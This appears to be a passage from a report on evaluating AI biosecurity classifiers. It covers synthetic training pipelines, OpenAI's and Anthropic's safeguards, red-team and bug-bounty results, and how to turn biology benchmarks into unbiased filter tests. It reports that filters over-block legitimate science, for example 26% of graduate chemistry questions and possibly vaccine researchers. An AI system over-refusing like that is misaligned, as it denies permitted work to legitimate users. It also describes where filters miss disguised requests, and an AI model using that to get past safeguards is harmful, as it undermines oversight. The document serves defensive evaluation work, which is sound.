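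Large companies mainly lack independent tests. They can pay experts to write more examples, but a test that a company designs and grades itself will tend to reflect its own assumptions about what attackers do. Smaller developers and academics may have no positive examples at all, which makes it hard for them to train a classifier as well as to test one.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* examines Shieldstral, a safety classifier that the French company Mistral released without disclosing how it performed on major biosecurity tasks. Mistral may have had its own results and chosen not to publish them. LatchBio, whose staff helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, adapted that benchmark to test Shieldstral and similar classifiers. Someone without access to the restricted tasks could not have run the same test or checked LatchBio's findings.

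### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Open data would let other researchers check the labels, repeat the tests and find mistakes. It would also help researchers without an established reputation. Marshall and colleagues offer data access to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. This is a sensible precaution, but a new research group would find the requirement hard to meet.

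Access committees can cause problems of their own. Those that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

The main argument for restricting publication is that developers cannot recall the copies if a benchmark turns out to be more hazardous than they expected. BlueDot also warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many groups decide separately whether to publish something risky and the least cautious group ends up deciding for everyone. If 25 groups each had a 4% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%.

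The case for restricting access is strong for dangerous answers and for large, organised sets of positive examples, but much weaker for benign prompts, labelling policies, expert agreement rates and summary results. Evaluators could publish most of the latter without helping an attacker much, although published prompts would gradually lose their value as tests. SecureBio already publishes models' overall refusal scores without the prompts behind them.

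### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a formal system for deciding which biological data to restrict. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by how much they could help an AI model acquire dangerous capabilities. These levels are separate from laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | Data covered | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
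| BDL-1 | Genome and protein data from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity accreditation |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on viral variants with enhanced traits, from families that could cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

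Technical controls also become stricter with each level, from access logs and download limits to secure computing environments at the top two levels.

The proposal has some experimental support. When developers left viral data out of the training sets of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Further training on viruses that infect humans made Evo 2 better at predicting sequences it had not seen. Bloomfield and colleagues still call their example data types preliminary. They would have to revise the levels if models could learn the dangerous capabilities from less sensitive data.

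None of the levels mentions question-and-answer text. Read literally, the definitions put any benchmark prompt, however dangerous, in BDL-0, which has no restrictions. Even the toxin sequence in the protein-production task would probably belong there, because the restricted levels all concern viruses. An item could fall into a higher level if it came with restricted viral data, but the proposed rules would apply only to newly created data.

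This is not necessarily an oversight, because the BDLs have a different purpose. They address models that learn from biological measurements and might then help design a pathogen. A labelled request teaches such a model very little about viruses. It is hazardous because a person might read it and learn what to ask, so a system for classifying benchmark items would need different criteria.

However, some of the proposed controls would suit labelled text. In a trusted research environment, approved users bring their code to the data, and only checked results can leave. A developer could run its classifier on restricted test items there and take away its recall and false-positive rate. The developer would never see the items, and the evaluator would not need a copy of the classifier. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these environments are expensive to run, though testing a small classifier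 would need far less computing power than training a large biological model.

In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Each one trains on its own examples and sends back only updates to the model. This could help with rare positives, because companies could learn from one another's cases without exchanging conversations. It would require trust, compatible systems and a common labelling policy. Without a common policy, the companies would train the shared classifier on contradictory labels.

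### Proposals for sharing

Most current proposals would share test results instead of labelled examples. GovAI starts from the problem that developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards work or to compare them. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts safeguards by function. It does not identify the best combination, because researchers are still studying how to measure safeguards' resistance to new attacks.

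GovAI recommends that companies report their results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on benign prompts. This would make classifiers easier to compare, and a trusted evaluator could run the tests without releasing any items. However, shared benchmarks would not give smaller developers any training data. Developers would also be tempted to tune their classifiers to a few widely used benchmarks, so the holdout sets would matter even more.

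Governments can obtain evaluations under contract. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, which includes SecureBio, will provide the European Commission with tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing evaluations, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones for threats that current tests do not cover. This gives a regulator an independent source of test items, but the Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model can do, not whether a filter would stop it.

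Voluntary sharing of labelled biology examples would be less secure than a lasting system because it would depend on companies' goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* discusses a similar arrangement in cybersecurity, where Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model so that they could find and fix weaknesses. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it relied on one company's choice and not on a lasting system.

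The largest new institution in this area has other priorities. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published in October, announces a British organisation with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the text of the announcement, the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

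The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and on developing vaccines and treatments faster. The announcement does not mention labelled data for classifiers or a shared test set. But the lab will be an independent non-profit with ties to government agencies and several leading AI companies, so it could be a suitable place to hold restricted examples if its funders added that to its work.

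## How classifiers are trained on synthetic examples

Developers usually collect requests and ask experts to label them. A developer with almost no labelled examples can instead write down what the classifier should flag and have a language model generate matching examples. Each example already has a label because the developer chose its category before the model wrote it.

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team described this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The constitution is a written list of forbidden and allowed content. The team's first prototype used a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and most of its later tests used a narrower one on chemical weapons. The paper's example is the chemical one, but the steps would be the same for biology.

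### Writing the two lists

The list of forbidden activities is short and covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical agents, and evading the controls on buying them.

The allowed list is much longer and has three parts:

- harmless chemistry, such as the chemistry of cooking or school laboratory procedures
- harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID
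- harmless requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as gardening advice.

The allowed list includes forgery because this filter has a single purpose and other safeguards handle forgery. Some of the harmless entries, such as the purification of natural gas or release systems for a computer program, share vocabulary with the forbidden list. These hard negatives discourage the classifier from treating a word like "purification" as a sign of a weapon.

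To test how much the allowed list mattered, the team trained classifiers without the examples generated from it, keeping only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the examples from the allowed list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones through their effect on the threshold. A classifier that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking it, so it misses more attacks.

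### Generating the examples

The team gave the lists to a "helpful-only" model, a language model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The model wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.

If the allowed list for a biology filter included "explaining how vaccines are stored", the model might write a question about why some vaccines have to stay frozen, followed by an answer, and both would enter the training set as negatives. With 50 categories, 200 requests for each and ten variations of every request, a developer would have 100,000 labelled requests from only 50 human labelling decisions.

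A label is accurate only if the text matches its category. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic, and a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat similar text as harmful. The team therefore used another language model to find and remove refusals.

The next step is augmentation, which alters each example without changing its meaning, so that the label still applies. The team translated and paraphrased examples, changed the background instructions given to the model, and added disguises that attackers are known to use. Classifiers trained with more of these alterations generally resisted attacks better.

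For the prototype, the team also had a language model invent new attacks. The team stopped using these when it trained the chemical-weapons classifiers, because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels less reliable. An automatic process can easily produce borderline text, but it cannot be trusted to label that text correctly.

Finally, the team added large pools of harmless conversations from outside contractors, not from customer traffic. People therefore supplied some of the negative examples even in this pipeline, where a model wrote the positive ones.

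### Training the classifier

The team fine-tuned a language model on the labelled examples. Starting with a model that had not yet been trained to refuse requests worked best. The team thinks this is because safety training gives a model a standard of harm that can conflict with the policy. For example, the model may classify every discussion of explosives as dangerous.

The input classifier reads the whole request and predicts whether it is harmful. The output classifier has a harder task, because it has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. In training, it gives a probability p after every token, and each probability adds to the error:

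loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The loss is far larger for a wrong prediction made with high confidence than for one made with low confidence.

A user who has read a dangerous sentence keeps that information even if the text after it is harmless, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. During training, the team gradually moved from using the score at each token to using the highest score up to that point. Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because only one token then affects the update.

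A developer could give a large language model written instructions for spotting dangerous text instead of training a classifier. The team tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without examples in the instructions. The classifiers it trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run.

### Setting the thresholds

The team then looked for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within three limits:

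- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a rate of at most 5% on WildChat conversations with a single turn
- an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal.

### What the 2025 tests measured

The team tested its chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 attempts to get past them, using disguises it had kept out of the training examples. With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The test is good evidence about unfamiliar disguises but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar topics, because all the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions.

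To measure false positives, the team tested the chemical weapons classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. A version with the broader CBRN constitution, which includes biology, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

People also attacked the CBRN prototype through a bug bounty. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would work on ten target questions, and none found one. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for an everyday filter. The team later ran a sample of the participants' prompts against the version with the 1.74% rate, which blocked more of them than the prototype had. But the participants had not been targeting that version,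 and might have done better if they had.

### Why a low flag rate says little about biologists

The same paper has false-positive figures for several kinds of chemistry, all for the chemical-weapons classifiers.

| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% |
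| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 1.50% false positives |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% false positives |

Users who asked about chemistry had about nine times as many extra blocks as users in general. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the graduate-level questions. That figure doesn't predict how often working chemists would be wrongly flagged, since few of them ask a chatbot exam questions. But the rate was higher on the harder exam than on the easier one, which suggests that the classifiers had trouble telling advanced science from dangerous science. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, and the team expects the problem to shrink as models improve.

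There is no reason to think classification is easier in biology. Some of the most useful questions in virology are about how viruses enter cells, spread and escape immunity, and a biosecurity policy has to cover these same questions.

Later Anthropic classifiers use a stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat, but the flag rate among biologists can still be much higher than this average over general chat.

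Cunningham and colleagues' probe met that target but still flagged more benign science than their separate classifiers did. They suggest generating synthetic examples specifically to teach classifiers where the boundary lies.

### Training a probe, and soft labels

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, used the same synthetic pipeline to train exchange classifiers and probes. For the exchange classifier, the researchers had the standard input classifier read the answer as well as the request, which needed no special training.

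The probe needed a different training rule because it scores every token, while each label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If z is the averaged score at a token, the weight of that token is

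w = exp(z / τ) / (the sum of exp(z / τ) over all scored tokens)

The researchers set τ, which controls how unequal the weights are, to 1. In an exchange with just two scored tokens, at −4 and +4, the lower one would get about 0.03% of the weight and the higher one the rest. The probe can therefore give low scores to the opening of a dangerous exchange with almost no penalty in training. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty, as it should, because a single flag cuts off the answer.

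The researchers also replaced the pipeline's labels with soft labels. A hard label is either 0 or 1, while a soft label is a probability, such as 0.7, that another model assigns. In this case the other model was a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. With a soft label *q*, the loss becomes

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals q. A probe trained on a label of 0.7 learns to be fairly suspicious, not certain. This can carry useful information about borderline cases, but the 0.7 is one model's opinion. If an expert would have passed the exchange without hesitation, the probe learns the model's mistake.

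Soft labels gave similar results to hard labels from the pipeline. One likely reason is that the labelling classifier was itself trained using a constitution, so its labels added little information. After the probe had trained on about a quarter of the training set, more examples of the same kind did not improve it.

On roughly 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. This is a better test than one built from the synthetic pipeline because people wrote the attacks. But a language model labelled the exchanges by judging whether each answer was harmful.

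### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's 2025 system divides the work differently. Its topic classifier needs only to recognise biology, which is a much easier thing to label than danger. The reasoning monitor then applies a taxonomy whose most important categories are:

- Biological weaponization: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology: help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can replicate itself.
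- Low-risk dual-use biology: general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

OpenAI acknowledges that the high-risk category can include work on vaccines and treatments. Blocking a vaccine researcher can therefore count as a correct decision under this policy and would not appear in the false-positive rate.

The two stages have separate test results, which are not comparable.

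| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this about biology? | Is this weaponization or dual-use content that gives real help? |
| Test data | Prompts and answers representing ordinary traffic | Deliberately difficult prompts and answers |
| Source of labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

The topic classifier's recall of 0.960 measures agreement with synthetic labels. If the labelling process missed some biology, the classifier could miss it too without lowering its measured recall. OpenAI chose the threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95, so a result just above that was to be expected.

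The monitor's recall of 0.838 was measured with better labels but on an unusual set of examples. Many were included because an earlier monitor missed them or because they are close to the boundary, so recall on more obvious requests is probably higher. Recall on attacks nobody has thought of yet could be lower.

Multiplying the two figures, which gives about 80%, does not show how much dangerous content the system catches. The 0.960 covers biology in general, while the system's overall recall depends on how often the first stage recognises *dangerous* biology, including biology that someone has tried to disguise. OpenAI did not publish that figure.

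These results date from July 2025, and OpenAI has since released several more capable models. OpenAI still used the general approach in June 2026, when it contrasted its widely available flagship models, which have real-time blocking, with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which does not.

### Two academic systems

University researchers have none of this traffic and few red-teamers, and their systems show what can be done without them.

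In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) built a filter that needs no training examples. By default, it searches for words on a list of virus-related terms, including near-matches in spelling. They tested three lists on 60 prompts, half of them harmful.

| List | Harmful prompts caught (of 30) | Safe prompts blocked (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 13 | 1 |
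| Chosen by people | 18 | 2 |
| Comprehensive | 22 | 13 |

The researchers consider the middle list the best balance, although it missed 12 of the 30 harmful prompts. The test set is so small that one changed result moves either rate by more than three percentage points. The researchers acknowledge this statistical uncertainty and recommend repeating the work on public benchmarks.

In a much larger experiment in the same paper, Meng and Zhang ran the lists over CORD-19, a collection of research papers about coronaviruses, as if preparing it for training a model. The compact list removed 0.46% of the records, the middle list about 21% and the comprehensive list about 70%. The comprehensive list, which caught the most harmful prompts, therefore also matches most of the literature on an ordinary research subject. These percentages are not estimates of how often the filter would block a question,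 because a whole record has more chances to contain a listed word than a short prompt does.

In the paper's most striking result, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 59.7% to 3.0% after the researchers trained the underlying model to refuse. This is evidence more about refusals than about the filter.

*BioShield* (2026) uses one language model to rate the current request from 1 to 5 for harm and another to judge whether the intent is unsafe. The system adds these scores to those from recent turns, each with its own weight, and rewrites or refuses the request if the total reaches a threshold. Including earlier turns is sensible because a conversation can approach a dangerous subject gradually.

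The evidence for the system is thin. The paper reports that the request scanner reduced the success rate of attacks over several turns to 22.7%, but it doesn't give the number of conversations or the rate without the scanner, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. The accompanying dataset, which borrows some questions from WMDP, lists single queries, so it can't show whether the system recognises a dangerous conversation. The developers describe their results as preliminary and the system as unfinished.

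### What the classifier inherits

A classifier trained on synthetic examples inherits the gaps in the policy used to generate them. If the policy's list of forbidden activities leaves out a dangerous one, the generating model writes no positive examples of it, and a test set generated from the same list won't contain any either. The classifier could then have perfect recall on that test and still miss the activity entirely. An advantage of a written policy is that developers can add the missing category, but only once someone notices the gap. OpenAI concedes that its policy boundaries may conflict with experts' judgements where the experts have not reached a consensus. It responds by making the policy cautious, which shifts some of the burden to legitimate users.

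The classifier can also learn to recognise the generator's style. Language models tend to write complete, tidy questions, whereas people leave out context, misspell things and paste in half a page of notes. The risk is greatest if a model wrote all the positives and people wrote all the negatives, because the classifier can then predict the label from style alone. The allowed list protects against this by supplying negatives from the same generator. This may partly explain why removing those examples did so much damage in the 2025 experiment, though the Anthropic team's explanation is that they make the boundary between harmful and harmless content clearer.

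Paraphrasing and translation add variety, but if a language model does the paraphrasing, its habits remain in the text.

Labelling errors matter most when they are consistent. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but if a labelling model always treats work on a particular virus as dangerous, the classifier learns that as a rule. If a similar model then grades the test, it may make the same mistake and mark the classifier's error as correct. This is a practical concern, since the 2025 team found that its automatic grading had difficulty distinguishing general knowledge from information that would help someone to act.

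Finding these faults requires items that other people wrote and labelled without using the developer's lists, generator or grader. More synthetic data from the same source would not expose them.

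## Biology benchmarks as out-of-distribution tests

Biology benchmarks are a source of test items that a classifier's developer did not write. Experts have written several thousand questions for them, and anyone can download many of these. The questions are meant to measure what AI models know about biology or can do with it, so they lack the labels needed to test a classifier. Testers have to convert them first, and a careless conversion can produce a test that a useless classifier would pass.

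### What "out-of-distribution" means

Statisticians describe a labelled dataset as a sample from a probability distribution P(x, y), where x is an item and y is its label (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). The distribution depends on who chose the topics, who or what wrote the text, and which policy decided the labels. A test is out-of-distribution if a different process produced its items, so that

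P_test(x, y) ≠ P_train(x, y)

The two distributions can differ in three ways:

- Input shift: P(x) changes, but P(y | x), the chance that a given item is a positive, stays the same. For example, a language model wrote the training requests in tidy sentences, and hurried biologists typed the test requests.
- Labelling shift: P(y | x) changes. The same request to design a toxin binder is a negative under one policy and a positive under another.
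- Prevalence shift: P(y), the share of positives, changes, but the positives and the negatives each look the same as before. For example, half the training examples are positives, compared with one in 100,000 exchanges in real traffic.

Testers want input shift because it shows whether the classifier can apply its policy to unfamiliar text. Prevalence shift does not affect recall or the false-positive rate, and a tester can correct precision for it with simple arithmetic.

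Labelling shift makes scores misleading. Suppose a benchmark has 100 positives, but the developer's policy would allow 20 of them. A classifier that followed the policy perfectly would have a recall of 80%, while one that flagged everything would have 100%. A borrowed benchmark usually has all three shifts, so the tester has to remove the labelling shift by relabelling the items.

### Why a held-out slice is not enough

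Developers often set aside a random part of their synthetic data for testing. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples. It is not an out-of-distribution test, because the training and test data come from the same policy lists and language model and so have the same gaps.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a filter trained on 300 requests to design toxins and 300 to design harmless proteins, all drawn from the same protein database. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, the filter had an F1 of 0.992. That score is excellent, but it covers only requests built from that database, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle other kinds of requests, such as a virologist's question about a failed experiment.

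*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how misleading such scores can be. The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including ordinary requests, harmful requests and attacks on AI systems. A linear probe trained on these datasets had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from some of the same datasets. When Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one, the AUC across all these tests was 0.912. The chance that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one therefore rose from 0.3% to almost 9%.

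One possible reason is that datasets are easy to recognise. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and most of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so knowing the dataset was often enough to know the label. This is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on a group of datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and removing the 14 shortcuts that Fomin had identified made almost no difference. Seven standard techniques for helping classifiers generalise did not close the gap either.

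Fomin's data mostly concern attacks on AI systems, so the gap could be larger or smaller for biology.

### The benchmarks a tester can borrow

Marshall and colleagues distinguish benchmarks that test knowledge or practical capability from those that test refusals. The four in the table test knowledge or capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set that includes WMDP-Bio, and *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest of the four.

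| Benchmark | Size | Who wrote it | Format | Access | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 questions in the public release | Academics and technical consultants | Multiple choice, four options | Public | To measure hazardous knowledge and test ways of removing it from models |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 279 questions, 107 of them without images | Virology experts, for SecureBio | Questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting | Through SecureBio | To measure practical knowledge of virology |
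| LAB-Bench | More than 2,400 questions | Researchers at FutureHouse, a research organisation | Multiple choice | Mostly public | To measure how useful models are in biology research |
| ABC-Bench | Three tasks with up to 10 variants each | SecureBio and Active Site, a research organisation | Tasks for AI agents with software tools | One of the three prompts is withheld | To measure what agents can do in biology |

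WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions are proxies because Li and colleagues did not want to publish dangerous knowledge, so they wrote about its precursors, its components and closely related subjects. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Their paper reports 4,157 questions, including 1,520 on biology, but the public release has 3,668 in total, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

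VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains. A text classifier cannot use the 172 questions that depend on images. The same report describes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers similar laboratory skills for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. More of its questions might count as positives, but it too tests knowledge.

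LAB-Bench covers everyday research tasks such as searching the literature, understanding protocols and manipulating DNA sequences, so it is mainly a source of negatives. Its successor, *LABBench2* (2026), replaces multiple choice with open answers and sets the questions in more realistic contexts, so its items should need less rewriting.

ABC-Bench has at most 30 items, and the variants of each task differ only in details such as the DNA sequence. A classifier that recognises one variant will probably recognise the others, so as a filter test the benchmark is closer to three items than to 30.

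Capability tests are often designed to ignore refusals, which a filter test has to measure. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes a scoring method that takes whichever of A, B, C or D the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer. Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts from their accuracy scores. These methods suit tests of what a model can do, but a tester who reused the scoring along with the questions would learn nothing about the safeguards.

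### Is a WMDP question a true positive?

Researchers disagree about whether WMDP-Bio should be used as a ready-made set of positive examples. The argument for using it is that its subject is hazardous knowledge.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* describes WMDP questions as benign and notes that models rarely refuse them. Its developers wrote a separate set of dangerous requests to test whether models would comply. The benchmark's construction supports this view, since Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and published others. The answer to a multiple-choice question is also only a letter, which would not help anyone make a weapon.

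On the other hand, Li and colleagues chose the subjects to show what kinds of biological information would be harmful for models to share. A user who asks one of the questions without the answer options might get a detailed explanation that a developer with a strict policy might want to block. Li and colleagues also tested two models on the 122 private questions, before and after using a method to remove hazardous knowledge. Each time, the models scored about as accurately as they did on the public questions.

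The last result supports using WMDP to estimate what a model knows, but it is weak evidence about whether a filter should flag its questions. Similarly, students who do well in an introductory chemistry exam tend to do well in an advanced one, even though the introductory questions are easier.

Viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, are the benchmark's largest listed biology category and the subject of more than a fifth of its 1,520 questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research greatly benefits gene therapy, but they think wide public access to the information could be harmful. A service for gene therapy companies would probably reach the opposite conclusion, so whether these questions count as harmful depends heavily on the service's policy.

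WMDP-Bio is therefore best treated as a set of unlabelled questions, some of which will be positives under a given policy. Until someone labels them, the share that a classifier flags is almost uninterpretable. If *q* is the share of true positives, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

share flagged = qR + (1 − q)F

A classifier that flags 40% of the questions could be perfect if 40% of them are positives, but if 80% are positives and it flags no negatives, it misses half the positives.

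### Converting a benchmark

A tester can turn a knowledge benchmark into a filter test in six steps:

1. Choose the policy. The tester specifies which product the classifier protects, who its users are and what they may ask.
2. Relabel every item. At least two biologists label each question under that policy without seeing the classifier's scores, and the tester records how often they disagree.
3. Remove the answer options, along with instructions such as "choose one". The tester drops any question that no longer makes sense.
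4. Rewrite the question as a request that a user might plausibly type. The biologists then check the label again.
5. Check for overlap with the training data, including paraphrases.
6. Report the results for each source separately, at a threshold that the developer chose before the test.

The table shows steps 3 and 4 for an invented question about a miniprep, a routine method of extracting DNA from bacteria.

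| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Which of these is the most likely cause of a low yield from a miniprep? (Four options follow.) |
| Options removed | What is the most likely cause of a low yield from a miniprep? |
| Rewritten | my minipreps have been really low all week, same kit as always. what should i check first? |

The options sometimes reveal the correct answer as well as the format. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed every WMDP-Bio question that three language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions, or about two thirds of the public set. It also includes a version of 1,076 questions that can be scored without showing the options. This version would be a good starting point for a conversion, since its questions probably make sense without the options.

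The second label check is necessary because rewriting can change what a question asks for. Li and colleagues needed a biology prompt that an ordinary model would refuse, so they slightly reworded a WMDP question until the model refused it. The reworded version asked for help with a harmful goal, while the published questions test knowledge.

A language model can rewrite the requests, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) includes a prompt for doing so without changing their meaning. This is quick, but it brings back the tidy style the tester was trying to avoid. Biologists would do it better, particularly if they wrote the requests as they would for their own work.

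A public benchmark may overlap with a classifier's training data. For example, a developer who trained a classifier on the *BioShield* dataset, which borrows from WMDP, and tested it on WMDP-Bio could unknowingly reuse training items. Li and colleagues also wrote many questions from open-access papers, so a classifier's underlying model may have been trained on the source of a question even if not on the question itself. Exposure to these papers matters less for a filter than for a knowledge test, because they do not indicate whether a filter should block the question.

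Reporting results separately for each dataset matters because an average can hide a serious failure. When Fomin held out whole datasets, the probe caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, but only 43% of those in HarmBench, another such collection.

Converting questions takes much less time than writing new items. Converting all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions would take about 190 hours if two experts each spent a minute labelling each question before rewriting and another minute afterwards, and each rewrite took five minutes. Writing and reviewing the same number from scratch would take about 2,200 hours at the rates assumed earlier. But the converted set would contain few clear positives, because Li and colleagues removed the most sensitive questions.

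Biology benchmarks supply only short correct answers, so anyone testing an exchange classifier would also have to generate full responses, including hazardous ones for the positive examples.

### The answer-option shortcut

The most serious mistake is to skip the conversion and combine two datasets as they are. Suppose a tester uses the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions as positives and 10,000 ordinary chat messages as negatives. Consider a filter with just one rule, which is to flag any text that contains four answer options marked A to D. If nobody in the chat sample pasted in an exam question, the results would be:

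| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio questions | 1,273 | 0 |
| Chat messages | 0 | 10,000 |

The filter has perfect recall, no false positives and an AUC of 1 on the test set. In use, it would block students who pasted in their biology homework and let through every dangerous request written in ordinary prose.

A classifier trained on the same mixture could learn this rule because it is the easiest way to predict the labels. Even a classifier trained on other data could perform better on the test because of the difference in format. If it gave higher scores to anything that resembled an exam, it would separate the two groups without judging how dangerous the questions were.

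Removing the options would not fix this test, because almost all the positives would still be about biology and almost all the negatives would be about something else. OpenAI's topic classifier, which detects only biology, would probably get an excellent score.

Format can also mislead filters that screen answers. In Mahato's study, one rule-based filter relied so heavily on numbered steps that removing this feature changed 37% of its decisions.

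### Removing the shortcut

The best remedy is to take both classes from the same source. Relabelling WMDP-Bio does this, since under most policies some of its questions will be positives and others negatives. The toxin filter in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* also drew its harmful and harmless requests from one database. A shared source does not remove every shortcut. If biologists labelled every question about viral vectors as a negative, for example, a classifier could do well by recognising that topic.

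If one source has too few positives or negatives, the tester can combine two sources and put them in the same format. The tester can rewrite both as chat requests, but it takes less work to leave the positives as multiple-choice questions and add multiple-choice negatives, such as LAB-Bench questions or the roughly 105 graduate-level biology questions in GPQA. The filter then can't use the presence of answer options to tell positives from negatives, but the test measures how well it handles exam questions, which few users ask.

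A more informative design uses both formats for both classes. The figures in this table are invented, and each is the share of items a classifier flags.

| | Multiple choice | Rewritten as a request |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 92% | 61% |
| Negatives | 34% | 3% |

A tester who compared multiple-choice positives with chat negatives would report a recall of 92% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Both figures are correct for those items but misleading about the classifier as a whole. Recall is only 61% on requests that resemble real use, and the classifier flags a third of harmless exam-style questions because of their format. Matched pairs keep the topic constant as well as the format.

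Before running the classifier, a tester can also check for shortcuts by training a very simple program to predict the labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and the presence of answer options. If the program does nearly as well as the classifier, the test cannot show that the classifier recognises danger. Fomin similarly recommends checking how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart.

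### What a one-sided test can show

A one-sided test contains only positives or only negatives. WMDP-Bio questions that experts have labelled positive can measure recall, and LAB-Bench can measure false positives, but a filter has to do well on both.

Bad results are more informative than good ones. A classifier that misses 40% of correctly labelled positives has a gap, whatever the reason. If it catches all of them, it may have learned the policy, or it may simply flag all virology. Similarly, Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, which showed a weakness. A rate near zero could have meant that the questions were too easy to tell apart from dangerous ones.

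Good results on LAB-Bench have failed to carry over to other legitimate biology. Mahato tested two safeguard set-ups that blocked or altered 3.7% and 0% of answers to LAB-Bench questions. The same set-ups blocked or altered answers to 49% and 45% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*, which are much closer in subject to the dangerous ones. LAB-Bench can show that a filter does not interfere with everyday laboratory work, but it has too few hard negatives to show that the filter won't block virologists' legitimate questions.

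Combining two one-sided tests is reasonable if the tester uses the same threshold for both and reports recall and the false-positive rate separately. A combined AUC is more doubtful because it compares the scores of positives from one source with those of negatives from another, and any difference in style between the sources can raise it.

### How researchers have used borrowed data

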